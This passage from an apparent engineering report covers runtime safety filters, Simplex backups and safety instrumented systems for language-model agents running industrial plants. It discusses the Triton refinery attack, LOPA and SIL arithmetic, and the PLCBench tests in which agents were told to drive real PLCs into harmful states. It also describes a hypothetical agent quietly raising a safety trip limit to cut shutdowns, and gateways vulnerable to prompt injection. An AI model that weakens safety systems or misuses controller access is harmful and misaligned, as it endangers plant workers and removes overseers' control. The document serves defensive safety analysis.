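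Suppose a program built with the whole budget fails once in ten years on average, which gives it a 90% chance of running for a year without failing. If the team splits the same budget among three versions and follows the majority, each version fails three times as often, and the chance that at least two run for the year without failing is only 83%. If the team instead spends half the budget on the complex program and half on a backup with a tenth of its complexity, the chance that at least one runs for the year without failing is 99.6%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the switch between the programs never fails. The formula behind them expresses postulates about software, not a measured law.

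The design is older than the 2001 article and came from industrial control. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that turned down an improvement already demonstrated on a pilot plant. The improvement needed only minor changes to some PLC programs, but the person who wrote those programs had left the company, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped the whole process. Simplex was a way to install new control software on a running plant without completely trusting that software.

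*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have verified and a fast one they have not. A small program checks whether the fast program's output is sorted. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the data instead.

A control command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. The decision logic therefore judges a command by the state it would lead to, rejecting any that might take the plant outside the region the simple controller can handle and accepting all others. The agent can still waste energy or move blocks back and forth, as long as the plant stays recoverable.

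Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

### Recoverable states

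*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions of admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable states are a subset *R* of the admissible states. If the backup controller takes over anywhere in *R*, it keeps the plant in *R* from then on.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between an admissible state and a recoverable one with a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no brakes could stop it in time. A reactor at 85 °C can be in the same position if thermal runaway has begun. It is then recoverable only if the unreacted feed runs out before the temperature reaches its limit.

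*R* also depends on the backup controller. One that can cool the reactor and shut off the feed can recover from more states than one that can only cool it.

Engineers can calculate *R* in advance, or software can simulate the backup controller from the current state and check whether the plant stays within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues note that calculating *R* in advance reduces the computing needed during operation but can be intractable for complicated systems. Simulation is usually easier, but its forecasts become less accurate as the recovery gets longer, a drawback for slow processes such as reactors.

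### When the tank's backup must take over

For example, the level in a water tank might have to stay at or below 90 cm. The level rises by 0.5 cm a second while the inlet valve is open, and the valve takes 20 seconds to close. The backup controller can only close this valve. On the cautious assumption that water flows at the full rate until the valve has closed, the level rises another 10 cm after the backup takes over, so the backup must take over by the time the level reaches 80 cm.

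In general, the latest reading at which the backup can take over is

*L*<sub>switch</sub> = *L*<sub>max</sub> − *r*(*t*<sub>valve</sub> + *t*<sub>wait</sub>) − *e*,

where *L*<sub>max</sub> is the limit, *r* is the rate of rise, *t*<sub>valve</sub> is the closing time, *t*<sub>wait</sub> is any delay before the valve starts to close and *e* is the largest sensor error.

| Assumptions | Calculation | Latest reading |
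|---|---|---|
| Valve starts to close at once | 90 − 0.5 × 20 | 80 cm |
| Sensor may also read 1 cm low | 80 − 1 | 79 cm |
| Response also waits 30 seconds for an agent | 79 − 0.5 × 30 | 64 cm |
| Response waits 73 seconds instead | 79 − 0.5 × 73 | 42.5 cm |

The 73 seconds in the last row is the longest time Vyas and Mercangöz's agents took to settle on a heater setting. An owner who relied on agents that slow to stop the inflow would have to leave more than half the tank unused. Tabatabaeipour and Blanke say more generally, in *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*, that the time needed to detect, isolate and recover from a fault is critical to safety.

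The same arithmetic applies to the design in *From Detection to Action* (2026), where language-model agents propose responses to plant faults and test them in a simulator. If the agents find no safe plan within a time budget, the safety system takes over. With a 30-second budget, they would have to start on the tank's problem by the time the level reaches 64 cm to leave the valve enough time.

The interval between checks also uses up some of the margin. With a PLC that scans every 20 milliseconds, the level rises at most 0.01 cm between scans, but on BCOOLER's five-minute cycle it could rise 150 cm between checks. The decision logic for this tank therefore belongs in the PLC, however fast the agent is.

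Control must not return to the agent too early either. If it returned as soon as the reading fell below 79 cm, the agent might reopen the inlet and start the cycle again. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the level falls to, say, 70 cm. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a similar arrangement for a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. The complex controller may act only inside a region smaller than the one in which the simple controller can keep the pendulum upright.

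### Filters that alter a command

Switching fully to the backup can be more than the situation requires. If the agent asks for slightly too much heat, a safety filter can reduce the request and leave the agent in control. Hobbs and colleagues describe the filter's aim as keeping the actual input as close as possible to the desired one while enforcing the safety constraints.

One type of filter uses a control barrier function, *h*(*x*). Here *x* is the state of the plant, and *h* is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The plant model has the form d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes how the plant changes by itself and *g* describes the effect of the control input *u*. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, gives the condition that the filter enforces:

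*L*<sub>f</sub>*h*(*x*) + *L*<sub>g</sub>*h*(*x*) *u* ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. Its first term comes from the plant's own dynamics and its second from the input. On the right, *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0, so *h* may fall only more and more slowly as the plant approaches the boundary, and may not fall at all once it gets there. For *h* to be a control barrier function, every state in the safe set must have at least one available input that satisfies the condition. The filter chooses the permitted *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>nom</sub>‖², the squared distance from the requested input *u*<sub>nom</sub>.

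For the tank, let *h* = 90 − *L*, where *L* is the level, and let *u* be the inflow, from 0 to 0.5 cm of level a second. With the outlet shut and *α*(*h*) = 0.05*h*, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ 0.05 × (90 − *L*).

At 70 cm the bound is 1 cm a second, so every possible request passes unchanged. At 85 cm the bound is 0.25 cm a second, so a request for full flow is reduced to half flow. At 90 cm the inflow must be zero.

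This calculation assumes the filter can set the inflow instantly. If the valve takes 20 seconds to close, *x* must include its position. If water flowed at the full rate until the valve had fully closed, partial closing would achieve nothing, and the plain switch at 80 cm would be the better design.

The second type, the predictive safety filter, needs no formula for the safe set. It passes a proposed input unchanged if a feasible backup trajectory exists and otherwise adjusts the input as little as possible (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) sets this up as an optimisation problem that the filter solves at every step. The filter searches for a sequence of *N* inputs that stays within the limits on states and inputs and ends in a terminal set,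 a small region in which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. It applies only the first input and then plans again.

If it finds no new plan at the next step, it applies the next input of the last valid plan. It can keep doing this until the plant reaches the terminal set, so one failed search still leaves a safe plan to follow.

On the reactor, the terminal set might contain the states in which the vessel is cool and holds almost no unreacted feed. The backup plan would be to shut off the steam and the feed, open the cooling valve and keep stirring. At the start of a batch, the filter could allow 85 °C because this plan would still work afterwards. An hour later, with a lot of unreacted feed in the vessel, it might reduce the same request to 81 °C.

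Such a filter can also check combinations of values, which otgate's limits on single tags cannot do. In the earlier example, full feed released 150 kW of heat, but the jacket at half cooling removed only 100 kW. A filter with a model of the reactor could open the cooling valve further, or lower the feed from 8 to about 5.3 kg a minute so that the heat released would match the heat removed.

Filters have practical disadvantages compared with Simplex. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions chattering, in which commands alternate rapidly, and how much computation methods that predict reachable states need. It presents Simplex as an alternative for small real-time systems. Filters also need commands they can adjust by degrees. A filter can lower a setpoint from 85 to 81 °C, but there may be no safer version of "start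 drying cycle", so the system has to allow the command, refuse it or hand control to the backup.

### Results on physical equipment

Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex in 1995 on a real pendulum controlled by a personal computer. They invited audience members to modify the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. According to their report, these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. They did not report the number of attempts.

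Crenshaw describes a laboratory with nine model cars that sometimes collided. Their controllers depended on a camera system to locate them. She rebuilt the camera system's software as a Simplex architecture and added a confidence level for each car's location. In trials, the new system reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and cars stopped when their locations were uncertain.

The 99% is the share of locations that were correct, not the share of collisions avoided. If the system reported a car's position ten times a second, a 1% error rate would mean one wrong position every ten seconds on average, so stopping when in doubt is an important part of the design. Stopping works for model cars because a stationary car is usually safe, but a reactor in mid-batch has no equally simple safe action.

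F-16 fighters use the same principle, with the pilot as the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic collision avoidance system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A fixed minimum altitude would have been a poor substitute, because the height needed for recovery depends on speed and direction.

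### Filters behind language-model agents

These methods do not depend on how the main controller reaches its decisions, so in principle a language model can be that controller. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the idea to generative AI agents. Its filter has a fallback policy that supplies recovery actions, a monitor that evaluates each proposed action, and a rule for replacing unsafe ones.

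*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) comes closest among recent work to a guarantee for tool-using agents. It treats the software around an agent as the plant. Engineers choose a few true-or-false facts to describe the software's state, and logs provide data on how tool calls change those facts. A filter then restricts the calls to keep the probability of an unsafe outcome during a task below a chosen ceiling. The paper tests one filter, built from a scripted agent's logs, with that agent and three open-weight language models.

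The certificate is meant to cover any agent that respects the filter, so an owner could replace the model without repeating the analysis. But it only limits the probability of harm and does not rule it out. With a ceiling of 1% per task and 12 tasks a day, the guarantee would still allow an unsafe outcome about every eight days.

In robotics, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a system that puts control barrier functions behind a language-model planner to make minimal changes to the robot's motion commands. The survey also covers a method that checks whole plans against formal rules and repairs the unsafe ones. This method cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%, but one unsafe execution in 40 would still be far too many for a reactor that ran several batches a day.

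Published systems on laboratory equipment use simpler protection. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code on a trapped-ion platform* (2026), a language model writes control programs for a physics apparatus, and a separate program must authorise every call. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a coating machine under the same interlocks as its human operators. The paper also reports that a trapped-ion filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in tests. A campaign with 1,932 attack scripts showed that the filter's static stage, which inspects code before it runs, could be evaded.

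Both systems are closer to otgate than to a control engineer's safety filter, because they check whether an action is allowed without predicting its effects. The coating machine's safety layer has no model of the coating process. As of late 2026, no public test appears to have placed a barrier function or predictive filter between a language model and a working industrial process.

### The guarantee holds only for the model

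The main objection to these methods is that their proofs apply to a mathematical model, and the real plant may behave differently. Wabersich and Zeilinger, who helped develop predictive filters, warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make a filter fail and put the system at risk.

A small change to the tank can make the backup act too late. Suppose a second supply pipe raises the inflow from 0.5 to 0.6 cm of level a second, and nobody updates the decision logic. The backup takes over at a reading of 79 cm, when the true level may be 80 cm. The water rises another 12 cm before the valve closes, so the level reaches 92 cm, which is over the limit even though every part of the system worked as designed.

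One solution is to allow for disturbances in advance. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) constructs backup plans that satisfy the constraints for every disturbance within an assumed bounded set. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) designs its backup controller for uncertain dynamics with tube-based predictive control, which keeps the planned path far enough from the limits to leave room for deviations. If the tank's designers had allowed for an inflow of up to 0.6 cm a second, the simple controller would have taken over at 77 cm. This reduces the usable depth by only 2 cm, but the designers have to know that 0.6 is the right bound. A much larger bound would leave the agent little room to work in.

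Measurements can help set the bound. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes methods that learn from data how the plant differs from the model and shrink the range of assumed errors accordingly. Like the simulators used to train FKDPP controllers, these methods may be least reliable in emergencies, which are rare in plant data.

Wabersich and Zeilinger themselves propose a recovery mechanism for when the original filter has no solution. A second optimisation problem, which always has a solution, relaxes the constraints and steers the plant back to the states where the filter works again. The plant may violate the original constraints on the way back, which is acceptable for a limit set well below the point of damage, but not for the rim of a tank that holds acid. They demonstrated the method with numerical examples, not on equipment.

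*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the decision logic execute correctly in every control cycle. A fault in the operating system could stop either one. Sha therefore requires that the backup controller be protected from faults in the complex software, and suggests building the controller into a programmable chip that does not depend on an operating system. In the 1995 design, a safety unit handles all communication between the untrusted program and the rest of the plant. The guarantee would not cover an agent that could reach the PLC by another route or rewrite the backup controller's program.

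Some faults defeat both the agent and the backup. If the level sensor sticks at 60 cm, its reading never triggers a switch to the backup, and if the inlet valve jams open, the backup cannot stop the water. Protecting against these faults requires a second sensor and a second valve that neither controller uses.

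## The Triton attack and the independent safety system

A stuck level sensor or a jammed valve can make both an agent and its simple backup controller fail. Hazardous plants guard against such faults with a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has separate sensors, logic and valves that act regardless of what the ordinary controls are doing. An owner who lets an agent write setpoints relies on this separation. In 2017, attackers breached it at a refinery in Saudi Arabia and installed malware on the SIS.

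### What happened at the refinery

The main official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, which summarises an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. According to the indictment, he and others broke into the refinery's systems between May and September 2017 and installed malware, which researchers call Triton or Trisis, on safety equipment made by Schneider Electric. They allegedly designed it to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared to run normally. Prosecutors would still have to prove these allegations. The department doesn't name the refinery, but Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea.

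Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports the technical findings of the security company FireEye and its investigation team, Mandiant. They found that the attacker gained remote access to an engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to program the safety controllers, and used Triton to reprogram the controllers from there. Each controller has redundant processing units that check their program code against each other. The code failed this check, and some controllers entered a failed safe state and shut the process down. The Justice Department counts two automatic emergency shutdowns in all.

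An E&E News article from 2019, reposted in knak.jp's *PetroRabigh へのmalware TRITON による攻撃*, describes a shutdown on the evening of 4 August 2017. Engineers apparently saw nothing else unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, and investigators found the malware only when they looked for the cause of the shutdown.

FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident, according to Infosec Institute's *Triton Malware Hits Critical Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia*. If the altered code had passed the check, the refinery would have kept running with protection that might not respond when needed. The shutdowns were therefore a partial success for the safety system, which failed safe because the attackers made a mistake. A more careful version of the malware might have gone unnoticed.

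FireEye disclosed the attack in December 2017, and Schneider confirmed it and sent its customers a security alert. Insurance Journal (2017) called it the first report of hackers breaching a safety system at an industrial plant. According to the indictment, in 2018 the same group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them.

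### The network connection and the key switch

The refinery's safety controllers were separate devices, but someone outside the building could reach the workstation that programmed them. Separate sensors and valves protect against a fault in the ordinary controller, but not against a person or program that can change what the safety logic does with the readings. Dark Reading notes that the indictment also shows how attackers can use access to a company's office network to get into its control network. The usual defense is to divide the network into zones.

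An AI agent with an account on such a workstation would have the same access without any malware, and it could weaken the safety system without a hostile goal. If an owner asked it to reduce unnecessary shutdowns on the example reactor, where the SIS cuts off the steam at 110 °C, the agent might raise that limit to 120 °C. Production would improve, every screen would look normal, and the change would matter only if the reactor overheated.

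Software on a workstation cannot turn the controller's key switch. With the key in the "Run" position, as NIST advises, the controller should reject a new program no matter who sends it, so an attacker would also need someone at the cabinet to turn the key. If engineers leave the key in the programming position to avoid walking to the cabinet, the workstation's login becomes the last barrier. At the refinery, the key switch did not stop the malware from getting onto the controllers.

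The safest arrangement is to give the agent no account on the safety workstation and no write access to the SIS. The agent can still read a copy of the safety system's status, so that it can stop requesting more heat after a trip.

### How engineers decide how much protection a plant needs

Two international standards govern safety systems like the refinery's. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both cover a system's whole life, from the first hazard study through design, testing and modification to removal.

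As of late 2026, the current edition of IEC 61508 is still the second, published in 2010. The vote on part 1 of the third edition has a closing date of 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The IEC 61511 series that IEC has sold since February 2026 still contains part 1 from 2016 with its 2017 amendment.

Neither standard is mainly about attackers. According to its scope, the new IEC 61508 sets no requirements of its own for malicious action outside the hazard and risk analysis, and it refers readers to the security standard IEC 62443. A plant can therefore have a well-designed safety function on paper and still be vulnerable to an attack like Triton.

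The work starts with a hazard analysis. A team goes through the plant section by section, asks what could make the flow, level or temperature deviate from its intended value, and judges how bad the result would be. Process Improvement Institute's *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026) describes such a team's qualitative judgement as excellent for most scenarios, but notes that it depends on the members' experience.

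Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) then roughly estimates how often each serious scenario would lead to an accident. The team multiplies the frequency of the initial problem by each independent protection layer's probability of failure, then compares the result with the highest accident frequency it will tolerate. To count as independent, a layer must be able to stop the accident without relying on whatever caused the problem or on any other layer.

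Chambers (2020) works through an example for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. Petrol from a ship overfills a storage tank, and the vapour explodes, as happened at Buncefield in England in 2005. Three layers of protection could prevent this: an alarm from the tank's ordinary level gauge, a second operator who checks the level by other means, and a separate automatic trip. Each fails one time in ten when needed.

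| Cause | Times per year | Alarm fails | Second operator fails | Trip fails | Explosions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0000033 |
| Staff open the valves to the wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0000060 |
| Staff miscalculate the free space | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0000060 |
| Ship sends too much | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0000060 |
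| Inlet valve fails open | 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0000007 |

The last column also includes the chance that the vapour ignites (0.8) and that the weather is calm enough for a cloud to form (0.03). For the two equipment faults, it includes the share of the year in which the tank is filling (0.137). The total is about 0.000022 explosions a year, and the target is 0.0000001, or one in ten million years. To meet the target, a new safety function may fail on at most 0.0000001 / 0.000022, or about 0.0046, of the occasions when the plant needs it.

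Chambers mainly argues that a team must include all the causes in one sum. A team that looked only at the worst single cause would have accepted a failure probability of 0.017, nearly four times what the full sum allows. He stresses that his input figures are typical of the studies he has reviewed and that others should not copy them.

An agent that ran the ship transfers would add a row to this table. If it started one overfill a year and all three layers worked as well against it as against a human mistake, the total would roughly double, and the new function would have to fail on no more than 0.0022 of demands. At ten overfills a year, the limit would be 0.0004. An agent on the control side, unlike AI inside a safety function, is treated in the analysis mainly as a cause of demands, so an owner needs an estimate of how often it will cause them.

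### SIL bands and proof tests

IEC 61511 sorts these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A demand is a moment when the plant needs the safety function to act, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function fails to act. For functions the plant needs often, engineers may instead use the number of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). The bands below come from Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*.

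| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

Chambers' tank needs a SIL 2 function. The agent that caused ten overfills a year would raise the requirement to SIL 3.

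A safety valve may sit open for years and then stick when it has to close. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, because the safety function has stopped working and the operators' screens don't show it. Technicians run proof tests to find such failures. For example, they simulate a high temperature and check that the steam valve closes.

If dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate *λ* and the tests are a time *T* apart, a failure stays hidden for half the interval on average. The probability of failure on demand is then about

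PFD = *λT*/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, explain the PFD as the average share of time that the function is out of action. With one failure per hundred years (*λ* = 0.01) and yearly tests, the PFD is 0.005, within the SIL 2 band. Testing twice a year would halve the PFD.

Engineers estimate the failure rate *λ* from records of how equipment breaks, so it would not reflect Triton's effect. Once someone has disabled a safety function, its probability of failure is 1, even if its certificate lists a lower figure. A proof test could reveal the change, but if tests are yearly, the change might go unnoticed for up to a year.

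### What happens when an agent keeps reaching the limit

An agent that saves energy or time often does so by running closer to a limit, as BCOOLER did with its supply-water temperature. Suppose the reactor's temperature reached the 110 °C trip limit once in ten years under human operators, but reaches it ten times a year under an agent. If the SIS cuts off the steam each time and nobody gets hurt, the owner may conclude that the agent's mistakes don't matter because the safety system catches them.

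The accident rate shows why this is wrong. Assume that the safety function has a constant failure rate *λ*, that demands arrive at random at an average rate of *D* a year, and that each test finds and fixes any fault. An accident happens if the function fails and a demand arrives before the next test. For a failure with a time *s* left until that test, the probability of at least one demand is 1 − *e*<sup>−*Ds*</sup>. The failure is equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so averaging over all values of *s* from 0 to *T* and multiplying by *λ* gives

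accidents per year = *λ*[1 − (1 − *e*<sup>−*DT*</sup>)/(*DT*)].

This holds as long as failures are rare compared with tests. The table uses *λ* = 0.01 and yearly tests, and the last column shows the simpler estimate *D* × PFD.

| Demands per year | Accidents per year | One accident in about | *D* × PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,070 years | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 270 years | 0.005 |
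| 10 | 0.0090 | 110 years | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 100 years | 0.5 |

The agent has made an accident almost 19 times as likely, although the safety function is exactly as reliable as before and has passed every test. In a plant with a hundred such reactors, the expected accident rate would rise from about one every 20 years to nearly one a year.

When demands are rare, the formula reduces to *D* × PFD, so doubling the demands doubles the accidents. When demands are frequent, the formula approaches *λ*, because a demand follows almost every failure before a technician can find it. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Tveit, 2015) describes the same two limits. At ten demands a year, *D* × PFD is far too pessimistic because it does not account for the need for a new failure before each accident. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* covers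 low, medium and high demand rates in a single expression.

Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) modelled a redundant safety system with two channels. They found that the usual PFD formulas increasingly overestimate the danger as demands become more frequent, while the formulas for failures per hour can underestimate it at intermediate demand rates.

A successful trip shows that the safety function was working at that moment, so some engineers count demands as tests. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* derives an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) on that assumption. Demands are useful as tests in a redundant system, where one may expose a broken channel while the other channel still shuts the plant down. With a single channel, a demand exposes the fault only when the system fails to shut the plant down, which is too late to prevent the accident.

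The assumption that demands are random may also not hold for an agent. If the agent retries the same bad plan every time an operator resets the trip, it may cause ten demands in one afternoon. In this formula, those ten are closer to a single demand, because a failure in some other month would coincide with none of them. But ten emergency closures in an afternoon also wear the valve, which may increase *λ*.

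Testing more often helps, but not enough. With ten demands a year, monthly tests would bring the rate down to about 0.0032, still nearly seven times what it was before the agent was introduced. Lundteigen and colleagues worked out a case in which a function that protects a flare system would need about four tests a year if it faced two demands a year, and about 36 tests if it faced twenty. They consider testing that often unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment.

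IEC 61511 also classes a safety function as high-demand if it is needed more than once a year. At SIL 2, a high-demand function must have hardware that still works after one fault, which usually means a second device. A single device can be enough for a low-demand function. An agent that raises the demand rate from once in two years to twice a year could therefore leave a plant with less hardware than the standard requires. Tveit finds the reason for setting the threshold at exactly one demand a year unclear, and the formula gives no sudden jump there.

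Owners should count demands on the safety instrumented system and compare them with the rate assumed in the hazard analysis. If the analysis assumed one demand in ten years and the agent causes two in its first three months, the analysis no longer describes the plant. The better remedy is to keep the agent away from the limit by lowering its maximum setpoint and revoking its write access after a trip until an engineer has found the cause.

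### How much credit a gateway can claim

A gateway that blocks bad setpoints reduces the number of demands, so an owner may want to include it in the LOPA as a protection layer. The relevant rule, clause 9.3.2 of IEC 61511, allows the owner to claim a risk reduction of at most 10 (a PFD of 0.1) for a protection layer in the basic process control system. This system consists of the ordinary controllers that run the plant, which need not meet the standard. Ed Marszal, a long-standing member of the American committee for safety systems, explains the clauses in a podcast for his consultancy, Kenexis.

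The standard doesn't mention gateways for AI agents. But an uncertified gateway deserves no more credit than an ordinary controller, so it could reasonably get 10 at most. Chambers applies the same cap to a separate trip that doesn't conform to the standard.

Ten is also a maximum, and the owner can claim it only if the layer meets certain conditions. According to Marszal, the layer must be designed for the specific hazard, independent of the cause and of the other layers, and open to audit and regular testing. The owner must also protect it from tampering and control changes to it. A policy file that an engineer can edit without review does not meet the requirement to control changes.

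A small test can provide some evidence for a factor of 10. If a gateway blocks all 29 harmful requests in a test, and these represent what the agent might really send, the owner can be 95% confident that the gateway misses fewer than one in ten. Choosing representative requests is difficult. A request that gets past a badly written software rule will get past it every time, whereas a valve sticks at random.

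Retries weaken the claim further. If ten different harmful requests each have an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. The factor of 10 applies to a single dangerous situation, so it doesn't apply to a gateway that allows unlimited retries.

A tenfold cut in demands on the safety system does not always make accidents ten times rarer. In the reactor example, going from 1 demand a year to 0.1 cuts the accident rate by a factor of almost 8. Going from 100 to 10 cuts it by only 9%, because at both rates nearly every hidden failure leads to an accident. The gateway therefore helps most when the agent behind it already causes fairly few demands.

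Under clause 9.3.4 of IEC 61511, an owner can also claim at most two protection layers that go through the same control system, and only one if the control system caused the problem. Marszal's example is an industrial furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the flame down to a minimum, and it can sound an alarm for an operator to act on. Both layers can count if a pump failure stopped the flow, but only one can if the flow controller caused the problem.

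An agent that writes setpoints through the control system is best treated as part of that system. The owner could then count either the gateway or the operator's response to a control system alarm as a layer of protection, but not both.

Chambers also limits how reliable an owner can claim the ordinary controls are when counting their failure as a possible cause of an accident. The lowest dangerous failure rate the owner can claim is 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour, or about once in 11 years. A lower figure would be hard to justify for a language-model agent, and a realistic one may be much higher.

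### When the gateway shares the fault

In Chambers' table, the alarm has a failure probability of 1 in the row for the stuck gauge, because it takes its reading from that gauge. It still gets its factor of 10 when staff open the wrong valves, because the gauge then reads correctly. A layer's credit therefore has to be assessed separately for each cause.

The same thing can happen on the reactor if the agent and the gateway both rely on a thermometer that reads low. The agent requests more heat, and the gateway allows it because the reading is well within limits. The gateway's risk reduction factor for this cause is 1, which means it doesn't reduce the risk.

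Even a small share of such cases removes much of the benefit. Suppose that without a gateway the agent would drive the reactor to its trip limit once a year, and that the thermometer is the cause one time in ten. The gateway stops nine-tenths of the other cases and none of the thermometer cases. That leaves 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 demands a year, so the gateway reduces demands by a factor of about 5. A second gateway that read the same thermometer could not raise that factor above 10, however good its rules were.

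Layers can share more than sensors. Marszal reads the notes to clause 9.3.5 as also listing processors, input and output modules, networks, program databases, engineering tools and the means of bypassing a device. He accepts a shared processor between two basic control layers if everything else is separate, because his fault analyses show that the pair can then still reach a combined factor of 100, though not 1,000. He also warns that a standby controller doesn't count as independent of the main one, since it takes over only if something detects the main one's failure. The units in a safety PLC do the same work at the same time and compare results, and a comparison of this kind exposed Triton.

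A gateway that uses a language model to judge requests may share the agent's vulnerability to prompt injection, and using a different model would not make the gateway fully independent of the agent. If the gateway uses fixed rules instead, the engineer who wrote them may have made the same wrong assumption about the reactor as the person who wrote the agent's instructions.

People can be a shared component too. HSE (2016) points out in its slides that operators carry out both control tasks and risk-reduction tasks, which makes it hard to show that the two are independent. On the reactor, the operator who approves the agent's request for more heat may also have to respond to the high-temperature alarm. Having just decided that the request was safe, that operator may be slow to believe the alarm. The owner should either have someone else approve the request or take no credit for the alarm response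 in the calculation.

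## Tests of agents with direct access to controllers, and network separation

A gateway limits only agents that have to go through it. In two tests published in 2026, language-model agents had a network connection to industrial controllers and instructions to misuse it. The tests show what a hijacked agent or an attacker's own agent could do with the equipment it can reach. They do not measure how often an agent makes mistakes during ordinary work.

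### Five models and four commercial controllers

In PLCBench, published in August 2026, Zhou and colleagues connected real PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a heated tank with inflow and evaporation, and a set of four connected tanks. A computer calculated the levels and temperatures, so nothing could physically overflow or burn.

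Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, readings from it and a harmful goal. It had to work out the protocol, the tags and how the control program behaved, within 100 actions and one hour. The rules let it read and write the running program's variables but not manage the controller.

The team first checked that each simulated plant stayed out of the harmful state for an hour without an agent. They also confirmed that a script with full knowledge of the setup could reach that state, so a broken test bench would not count as an agent's failure. Five models then attempted every pairing of controller and process three times, for 240 runs.

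| Furthest point reached | Runs |
|---|---|
| No valid read from the controller | 98 |
| Valid read, but no write to a variable that affects the process | 5 |
| Relevant write, but no abnormal state lasting 5 seconds | 22 |
| Abnormal state for 5 seconds, but the full goal not held for 30 seconds | 40 |
| Full goal held for 30 seconds | 75 |

GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, out of 75 successes across all models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had 15 successes, and Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 had between 5 and 9 each. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 pairings, but in all three attempts with only 9 of them.

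Almost all the early failures happened on two controllers. The agents found the Beckhoff controller's service in all 60 runs but obtained a valid read in only 12. On the Mitsubishi controller, they found the service in only 12 of 60 runs. When the team replaced the four controllers with software versions that all used one protocol, Modbus, all 60 runs reached a relevant write. An unfamiliar protocol can therefore delay an agent, but an owner should not count it as protection. A plant's own agent, if hijacked, would not face this obstacle because its gateway already supplies the tag names.

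In 141 of the 142 runs with a valid read, the agent also made a write that the controller accepted. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left the variables writable, so this rate isn't an estimate for plants in general. But many older controllers have no separate permissions for reading and writing, and their owners should assume that any program that can reach the controller can also change it.

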